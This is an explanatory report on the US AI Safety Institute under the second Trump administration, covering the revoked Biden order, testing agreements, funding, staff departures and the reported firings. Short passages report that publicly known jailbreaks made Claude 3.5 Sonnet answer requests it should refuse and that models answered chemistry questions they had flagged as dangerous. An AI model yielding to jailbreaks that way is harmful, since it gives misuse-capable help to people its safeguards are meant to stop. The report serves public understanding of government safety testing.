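# The US AI Safety Institute under the second Trump administration, January to June 2025

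## What was the US AI Safety Institute when Trump took office?

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office in the Commerce Department that tested advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that made them. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the executive order behind much of its work, and its director left. The US delegation went to an international AI summit in Paris without anyone from the institute, and news outlets reported plans for mass firings that could have included most of the institute's staff. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

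The institute had been announced less than fifteen months before Trump took office on January 20, 2025. By then it had published the results of two tests of unreleased models and had about $20 million in announced funding, and Congress had passed no law establishing it.

### An office that could test and advise

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. NIST is a scientific agency whose researchers have won Nobel Prizes, and it does not regulate. Organizations around the world use its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. Neither NIST nor the institute could license an AI model, order a developer to hand one over, or fine anyone for releasing one.

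Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, treated its lack of regulatory power as an advantage. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, she described the institute as "not a regulatory organization" and argued that the government needed a nimble research office to keep up with the newest models. She argued that companies would cooperate because a serious accident would set the whole industry back.

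The institute's advice could still influence developers if their customers asked about it. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidance on keeping people from misusing advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that a bank's chief technology officer might take such a document to Google or Microsoft and ask whether they were following it. Kelly agreed and pointed out that the federal government also buys AI systems.

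Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, announced the institute on November 1, 2023, in a speech at the AI Safety Summit in Britain (Rappler, *US to launch AI safety institute*). Britain was setting up its own institute (the UK institute, below), and Raimondo promised a formal partnership between the two. On the same day, the Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers environments in which to test for risks.

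At that point the institute was still a plan. Raimondo named its leaders three months later, on February 7, 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House, where she had worked on AI policy. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a NIST scientist who had led development of the Risk Management Framework. Paul Christiano then joined as head of AI safety. He had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, and his arrival gave the institute standing with researchers that a new government body would normally lack. By May the institute also had a presence in the San Francisco area, and NIST had gathered a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and nonprofits that did joint research with the institute under signed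 agreements.

### What Biden's order asked for

Two days before Raimondo's speech, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI that covered everything from immigration to housing. Section 4.1 concerned NIST. It gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce:

- a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like
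- a similar companion to NIST's existing guidance on secure software
- an initiative to create benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Much of this concerned "dual-use foundation models," the order's term for large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by evading human control.

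The order's main demand on AI developers was in Section 4.2. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report their plans for training such models, how they protected them from theft and the results of their red-teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Most models on the market in mid-2024 had used up to about 10^25 operations, Kelly told CSIS, so the rule was aimed at the next generation.

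Even under Biden, the power to demand information about AI models went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, rather than to the institute, which tested models. The bureau had still not finished the rules in July 2024. The institute's research on red-teaming could inform the bureau's questions.

The 270-day deadline in Biden's executive order fell on July 26, 2024. That day NIST published the two companion documents and a plan for international work on AI standards, and the institute released its draft guidance on misuse. Kelly said that no agency had missed a deadline in the order. By January 2025, NIST had delivered a good part of what Biden had asked of it. A national security memorandum of October 2024 had also made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers.

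*Executive Order 14110* (2023) did not create the institute, though officials often spoke as if it had. NIST's announcement of February 2024 described the institute as established "at the direction of President Biden", to support the duties that the order gave the Commerce Department. But the order, which runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, never names the institute. It does establish a White House AI Council, and it instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security to form an AI Safety and Security Board. For the work on testing and standards, it names only the Commerce Secretary and the director of NIST, and lets them decide how to organize it. They chose to create a new office. Revoking the order would therefore cancel the tasks without closing the office.

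### Testing by agreement

The institute could not require developers to share their models, so it needed their agreement. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

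No law obliged either company to sign, but leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would allow outside testing, and Kelly presented the agreements as following from such promises. The institute gained early access but no way to delay a release.

For example, OpenAI gave the American and British institutes access to its o1 model for a limited period before launch. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the company before o1's release on December 5, 2024. NIST published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on December 18.

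The testers examined whether the model could help with hacking or with biological research that could be misused, and how well it could write software and improve other AI systems. In some tests they asked it questions with known answers. In others they let it act as an agent, giving it software tools and a task and counting how often it finished. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American side with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The institutes compared the model with four earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

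| Test | Run by | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved | US institute | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks, share solved | UK institute | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the most humans have achieved) | US institute | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks, share solved | UK institute | 50% | 67% |
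| General reasoning tasks, share solved | UK institute | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 was mostly on a par with models already in use, except in cryptography. On the American set of 40 cyber challenges, o1 solved 18 and the best comparison model 14. O1's 18 included three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. That is a small number of problems, and NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. On the British cyber tasks, o1 did worse than the best comparison model. In biology, where only the American results were public, o1 did about as well as the best earlier models on multiple-choice research questions, and better once the testers gave it specialized software, especially for work on DNA and protein sequences.

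The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted the prompts and gave the model simple ways to recover from errors, but acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. The agent results are therefore best read as a lower bound on what o1 could do. NIST called the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited.

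A month earlier the two institutes had published their first joint results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a fourth part of that exercise, on safeguards, the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The jailbreaks worked in most cases, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Other companies' models had the same weakness, and the institutes cautioned that such a result could not settle how risky a model was. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model on October 22, which shows that the American institute could report a weakness but the company decided what to do about it.

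### Money and staff

Congress gave NIST up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 to set up the institute, in a budget that cut the agency's overall funding by nearly 12 percent, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Another $10 million came in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to the federal government's own technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justified the investment on the grounds that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them.

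Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called the second sum a one-time grant and told FedScoop that she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had asked for a further $10 million in the regular budget but had not got it. Transformer's later account, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, describes $10 million from the same fund as a loan spread over two years, which would make the institute's funding look even less secure. The UK institute had about £50 million ($65 million) a year, by Allen's estimate in the CSIS interview, more than six times the American appropriation. In January 2025 advocates were still pressing Congress for more money, among them Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *Policy Memo Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

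The size of the institute's staff is uncertain, but it was a very small part of NIST, which had roughly 3,400 employees according to Fortune (2025). The institute had recruited people who could have earned far more in industry. When Axios reported in February 2025 on the threat to the staff, it gave no headcount but said that most were probationary employees because the office was so new. Probationary federal workers, usually in the first year or two of a job, have weaker protection against dismissal than their colleagues.

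### The attempts to write it into law

Congress had funded the institute but never passed a law to create it. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that the office was the product of an "agency-level administrative change", so a decision within the department could alter its scope or end it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described the institute as an agency established "on a temporary basis".

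Members of both chambers tried to fix this in 2024. The original text of the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* had a section on an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", which would have kept the name. On September 9, Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren introduced a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), it would write the existing institute into law and rename it. The new name in the text of the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* was the "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

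Four months before Trump returned to office, a bipartisan bill proposed removing "safety" from the institute's name. The bill's statement of purpose still had the renamed center evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Policy.

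The committee approved the bill on September 11, two days after its introduction, though it was the only AI bill of the session to meet any dissent. The Congressional Budget Office found in *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) that the bill would authorize only $10 million, as much as Congress had already provided for 2024, and extend by two years NIST's authority to hire experts outside the normal process. The estimate reached the committee on December 18, with about two weeks of the session left. The full House never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when the new Congress met in January 2025. Obernolte said in February that he would reintroduce it under the same name. His next attempt, H.R. 9363, was still moving through Congress in 2026, FedScoop reported.

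## What changed when Biden's AI order was revoked?

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was behind much of the institute's early work, but a separate Biden memorandum that assigned the institute duties by name remained in force until June 2026. The institute stayed open and continued testing new models. The clearest change came in March 2025, when NIST rewrote the agreement for outside researchers working with the institute and dropped "AI safety" from the skills it wanted them to have.

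### Two orders in four days

The revocation was expected, since the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI (The National, 2026). The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions. The order's text, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists Order 14110 as the 59th item, between an order on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

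Order 14148 also started two reviews. The directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council had to review agencies' actions under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend them where they saw fit. The National Security Advisor had to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued, including the one that gave the institute its duties, and recommend within 45 days which Trump should rescind.

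On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers on science, national security, and AI and crypto to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify any actions that conflicted with this policy or hindered it. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. Where that would take time, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. The same advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

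Neither order mentions the institute. Revoking Biden's order could not abolish it, because that order had not created it. David Robusto explained in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* that the Commerce Department had set up the institute under its own longstanding powers, so the staff would carry on unless Trump told the department to change course. The analysis was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had pressed Congress for more AI funding. The Conference Board, a business research group, also noted that the institute had a separate legal foundation, but thought its future unclear.

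Both of Trump's orders also contain a standard clause preserving the legal authority of departments and their heads. The next Commerce Secretary could therefore close the office or keep it under the powers Raimondo had used to open it. Trump's nominee, Howard Lutnick, was not due for a confirmation hearing until January 29.

Journalists reported the uncertainty accurately. On January 21, Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) described an office of about 30 people in Washington and San Francisco whose future was in doubt. The next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed the institute among the Biden policies still in place, "at least for now". Robusto expected career staff to follow the usual practice after a repeal and start nothing new until the incoming leadership had reviewed a program. He also predicted that the institute would at least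 get a new name. His group wanted the institute to survive, but it had wider support too. ARI and the trade association ITI had led more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, in asking Congress to write the institute into law.

The revocation more directly affected the reporting rule for AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Trump's general freeze on new regulations then paused it pending review. Robusto thought the rule was unlikely to survive as proposed, because some Republicans in Congress objected to using the Defense Production Act to collect such information from developers.

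The institute itself had less unfinished work, since only a few of Order 14110's deadlines fell in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The revocation did not withdraw documents that NIST had already published, although the new review could cover them. Trump also left in place, at least at first, two Biden orders from January 2025 that dealt with AI, one on building data centers and one on cybersecurity.

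### The memorandum that stayed in force

The institute's most detailed instructions came from the security memorandum Biden signed on October 24, 2024. A senior Biden official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the office, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and put it in charge of unclassified testing of frontier models (general-purpose systems near the cutting edge) for risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and autonomous behavior. The Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. Other agencies had to send the institute the results of their safety tests within 30 days. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute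 would tell the developer and pass on advice about reducing the danger.

The text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), from an online collection of AI laws and policies, also gives deadlines. Counted from October 24, 2024, they fell on these dates:

| The institute's task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Seek to test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperated | April 22, 2025 |
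| Issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks | April 22, 2025 |
| Develop or recommend ways to measure general abilities, such as science, mathematics and coding | April 22, 2025 |
| Help plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | May 22, 2025 |
| Report to the president on its safety assessments | July 21, 2025, then at least yearly |

Trump could have cancelled all of this himself. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a legal analysis written around the time of the inauguration, Shaw (2025) noted that presidents can generally revoke their predecessors' memoranda without permission from Congress. He expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to be revoked first. He thought the testing provisions were more likely to survive because they put no obligations on companies and served national security. Trump had himself ordered NIST during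 his first term to plan for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI.

The 45-day review of Biden's security memoranda was due to end in early March 2025, and the AI memorandum remained in force. An interviewer on a Just Security podcast about Trump's AI strategy, recorded after the January orders, counted it among the Biden policies that the new administration had so far kept. Its legal status does not show whether officials were carrying it out. Shaw noted that a president can informally tell agencies to stop following parts of a memorandum long before he issues a new one.

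On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden had addressed to the Commerce Secretary, among others. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds that memorandum and its associated guidance. Most of the new text concerns how the military and intelligence agencies should buy, use and control AI. It is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary and never mentions the institute or its successor. It assigns the writing of standard test methods for national security AI to the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* said that Biden's version had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological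 mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

The institute therefore had formal duties under Biden's memorandum for more than sixteen months of Trump's presidency. It does not appear to have completed the guidance for developers that was due in April 2025.

The institute first published draft guidance on misuse in July 2024. On January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration, it released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and invited comments until March 15 (NIST, 2025). The new draft added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on hacking, both subjects on which Biden had asked for guidance, according to the official notice reproduced by FR Tracker (2025). The notice also linked the draft to Biden's Order 14110, so the review that Trump ordered on January 23 could cover it.

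NIST kept the comment period open under the new administration but does not seem to have published a final version of the guidelines. In March 2026 the auditing company BABL AI added a note to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that still called the guidelines a draft and described them as an active project as of August 2025. A company blog is weak evidence, but it suggests that the April deadline passed with only a draft in public, and that the administration had neither adopted nor withdrawn the guidelines.

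### New terms for research partners

Members of the institute's research consortium worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner share work. Biometric Update reported that NIST sent members a revised version in early March 2025.

Smith (2025), citing reporting by Wired in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

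The new wording came almost directly from Order 14179, in which Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and named human flourishing and economic competitiveness as two of his policy's three aims. The phrase "human flourishing" had already appeared in his party's platform. The January orders did not mention the institute, but their language reached its research partners within about six weeks.

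Accounts differ on how far the revision went. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, which would restrict what they could study. Smith described a change to a list of desired skills and a new priority. Her account follows Wired's reporting and is safer to rely on. Either way, the agreement governed joint work with outside members, and separate agreements with developers covered the institute's own tests of new models.

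Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that research on fairness often measures whether a product works. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its answers to the other varieties showed 9 percent lower comprehension than its answers to standard American and British English, and were 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 15 percent worse for condescension. In another study, she and different colleagues asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Women appeared in 16 percent of the images, though they hold about 44 percent of such jobs in the United States. Smith argued that people who get worse results will trust and use the technology less, so neglecting the problem would undermine the administration's own goals. She added that calling such research "ideological" was itself a political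 stance.

The administration's reason, given in Order 14179, was that the United States had to develop AI free from ideological bias to keep its lead. The order did not define ideological bias. In July 2025, Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots displayed partisan bias. According to Michigan Public (2025), that order identified such bias with diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". At the signing, Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI ..."

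Both sides wanted less bias in AI, but they meant different things by it. Smith meant that a system served some groups worse than others. Trump meant that developers had built a political outlook into it, and some attempts to fix the problems Smith described could count as bias in his sense. A researcher who signed the revised agreement in March 2025 had little guidance on which kinds of study it favored. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, at an agency that had long protected its reputation for staying out of politics.

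The revision was also hard to reconcile with the 2024 security memorandum, which was still in force. In that memorandum, Biden had written that the government's voluntary safety tests should cover discrimination and bias where appropriate.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is hard to tell how much the new terms affected anyone's research. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, and required existing members to sign an amendment to stay. One of its six new task groups restarted the consortium's earlier work on chemical and biological security.

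### What the institute kept doing

The institute took on new work after the revocation. In February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, under the same kind of agreement that consortium members signed. The partnership combined Scale's expertise in writing tests with the government's expertise in the risks. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

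The partnership took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, DualChem, which Scale released in October 2026. By then the institute had changed its name twice. DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as one that might be dangerous. The institute had done this kind of research into misuse under Biden, and the work continued after NIST stopped asking its partners for skills in "AI safety".

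Testing before release continued too. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said the US and UK institutes had tested the model beforehand, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny*. They had also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. Both models were released between Biden's memorandum and its April deadline, and two was the number he had asked for. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that the testing took place under Trump, but it doesn't show how extensive the tests were.

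The institute also had an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that neither side had announced, unlike the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said on *The Ezra Klein Show* in March 2025 that xAI had signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. Unnamed sources told Axios that the two sides had negotiated and signed it under Biden.

Musk was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, which might shrink or close the institute, while his company, xAI, had a voluntary testing agreement with it. Some former officials and industry observers took the agreement as a good sign for the institute, assuming that Musk would see some value in it. Others worried about conflicts of interest, as they did about his many other dealings with the government. The agreement alone did not show that xAI was cooperating. The company had released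 its Grok 3 model in February, and Axios could not establish whether the institute had tested it, or whether xAI had ever offered the government a model to test.

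## How much did the institute lose in February and March 2025?

The institute lost its director on February 5, 2025, and its place in the US delegation to an AI summit in Paris the following week. It seems to have kept its staff, although Axios reported on February 19 that mass firings at NIST would leave the institute "gutted". Two weeks later, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, rather than the 497 first reported, and apparently none of them were from the institute.

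The director announced her departure publicly, but the reports of canceled trips to Paris and the counts of people fired at NIST come from unnamed sources.

### The director's departure

Elizabeth Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving after about a year as director. She wrote that the institute's future was "bright" and its mission still vital to AI innovation, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) quoted another part of the post, in which she said no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. The quoted passages give no reason for her departure, and she did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

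The change of administration is the most likely explanation for Kelly's departure. She had helped write Order 14110 while working on economic policy for Biden (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), and Trump had revoked the order 16 days before she left. But neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported that anyone had asked her to leave. Bloomberg's story, reposted in Awesome Capital's *U.S. AI Safety Institute director leaves role* (2025), quoted former Biden adviser Ben Buchanan as saying she had "built a startup that got things done within the bureaucracy".

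It is unclear who ran the institute after her. Two weeks later, neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head, Meyer noted. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left in January to lead a nonprofit that administers industry standards. Axios (2025) reported that Locascio's temporary replacement was Craig Burkhardt, the Commerce Department's chief counsel for technology under George W. Bush, and that Trump had not nominated anyone for the permanent job. Burkhardt was still acting director on June 10, when NIST (2025) presented slides on its leadership changes to its advisory committee. The slides list seven other appointments, six of them acting, and describe the plan to rename the institute, but do not name a head for it.

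The institute may also have lost other senior people. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, listed a leadership team of seven: Kelly, Elham Tabassi, Paul Christiano, a chief vision officer, an acting chief operating officer, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement. It is uncertain how many of the six besides Kelly were still there in June 2025.

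The institute continued to have trouble keeping a director. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned after three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

### The canceled trips to Paris

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, and expected around 100 countries to attend. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported beforehand that the administration had canceled plans to send institute staff and other officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Its account of the delegation's makeup came from three unnamed people, two close to the US plans and one who had been briefed on them.

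Vice President JD Vance led the delegation. A White House spokesperson told Reuters that it would also include Lynne Parker, the second-ranking official in the White House science office, and Sriram Krishnan, that office's senior adviser on AI. Parker and Krishnan knew the subject, but they worked on policy at the White House and did not test models.

The week after the Paris summit, Axios wrote that the institute's employees "had notably not been invited", and in May its article *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) said the institute had been "left out". "Not invited" is misleading because it suggests that the hosts had excluded the institute or that nobody had planned to send its staff. Reuters reported that they had been due to go but that the US government canceled their trips, along with those of other officials from two departments. The cancellations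 are therefore weak evidence that the administration had singled the institute out.

In November 2024, the institute had become the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began with nine countries and the European Union. According to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch, the members hoped to have three things ready for the Paris summit: a larger joint test of AI models, shared principles for dealing with AI-generated content, and a roadmap for later work.

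The members did complete the test. According to the report that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) issued for Paris, they tried two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages to see whether the models' safeguards worked equally well in each and whether software could grade the answers reliably. The automated grades looked fairly consistent at first, but human reviewers then disagreed with them in several languages, especially ones with less available training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The members also gave Mistral Large a set of hacking tasks, some translated into Japanese and Korean.

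Singapore, Japan and the UK led this exercise, and the report credits the United States only with input and analysis on the hacking tests. Three months earlier, the American institute had led the network's first joint test together with the British and Singaporean institutes. The members may have divided up the work for the second test before Trump took office, so he didn't necessarily cause the smaller American role.

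The institute's position as the network's chair seems to have suffered more. According to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute, the chair was undecided from the Paris summit until July. The slides list the change of US administration among the developments affecting the network.

Vance told the Paris summit on February 11 that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, free from ideological bias and good for workers, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His most quoted line, "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", appears in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

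Vance's speech was a poor sign for an office with "safety" in its name. But he mainly objected to regulation, such as European laws on online content and privacy, and the institute had no power to regulate anyone.

The United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities. Dozens of countries signed, including China, but the UK did not. Its government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Days later, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and disinformation, but kept it open, so refusing to sign did not commit a government to closing its testing office.

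### The mass firings that Axios reported

The threat to the institute's staff began with a government-wide campaign to dismiss probationary employees. These can include both new hires and recently promoted staff, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) explained.

An agency that wants to shrink its permanent workforce normally has to follow a formal layoff procedure, which includes notifying the state if the layoff affects at least 50 people in one part of the agency. The administration bypassed this procedure by dismissing probationary workers, citing poor performance. The institute was highly vulnerable to these dismissals because it had hired most of its staff within the previous year or so. An older office of the same size might have lost only a few people.

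On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the federal program that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios wrote that the institute "is gutted" but did not say how many of its staff would lose their jobs. All of this came from unnamed sources.

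Bloomberg's report the same day was more cautious. It said that NIST might fire "as many as roughly 500" people, some of whom had already received verbal notice, but it wrote only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Some of its sources, also unnamed, said that officials had not made a final decision on the scope. Both outlets were describing the same plan, but Bloomberg's report has held up better because it made clear that the plan could still change.

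Advocacy groups responded as though the institute might disappear. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that eliminating it would not make American companies more competitive. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". A former senior Commerce official told Axios that the government would know less about what the most powerful models could do, which might not matter in the short term but would be dangerous later.

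Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, made the strongest claims. He told Fortune that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI, and that the savings would be trivial. He was right about the savings, since the institute's budget was tiny by federal standards. But he went too far when he called the institute the only office protecting the country against catastrophe, because the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency shared the work of testing. The institute's role was to bring such agencies together, and since November 2024 it had led a task force on testing AI for national security that included both. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Green-Lowe qualified his claims about the cuts' effects with "if confirmed".

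House Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi, Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on February 25. They warned that firing so many recent hires would hold back the semiconductor program and the country in its competition with China.

Republicans were divided. Senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran had pushed back against gutting the institute, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). In public they were more restrained. Young stressed NIST's importance without directly criticizing the cuts, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), while Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was not worried and expected every agency to face cuts. Rounds had praised NIST's AI work before the threat arose, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces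 for Trump* (2024) that it might be one of the more efficient ways to provide such technical services to the whole government.

### The firings that took place

On March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 2 percent of the agency's staff and about 15 percent of the number first reported. Of the 73, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. Axios and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* both gave these two counts, and Axios also reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources.

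| | Reported on February 19 | Reported after March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST employees dismissed | 497 planned | 73 |
| CHIPS staff | 57% of those working on incentives and 67% of those working on research | 42 people |
| Technical staff | 74 postdoctoral researchers among those to go | None |
| The institute | "Gutted" | "So far been spared" |

One dismissed employee gave a higher estimate for the semiconductor program, saying that two-thirds of its staff had gone. Nobody seems to have reported a dismissal at the institute. Later in March, Axios wrote that the institute had "so far been spared" because of pushback from Congress, general support in the tech industry, and the technical expertise of its staff.

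The third reason fits the facts best. If the department kept technical staff throughout NIST, most of the institute's employees would have been safe without anyone making an exception for them. Pressure from Congress may have helped to shrink the overall list, but the semiconductor program, which the House Democrats had mainly written about, still lost the most people. That program also had a more determined opponent than the institute did, since Trump had repeatedly attacked the law behind it.

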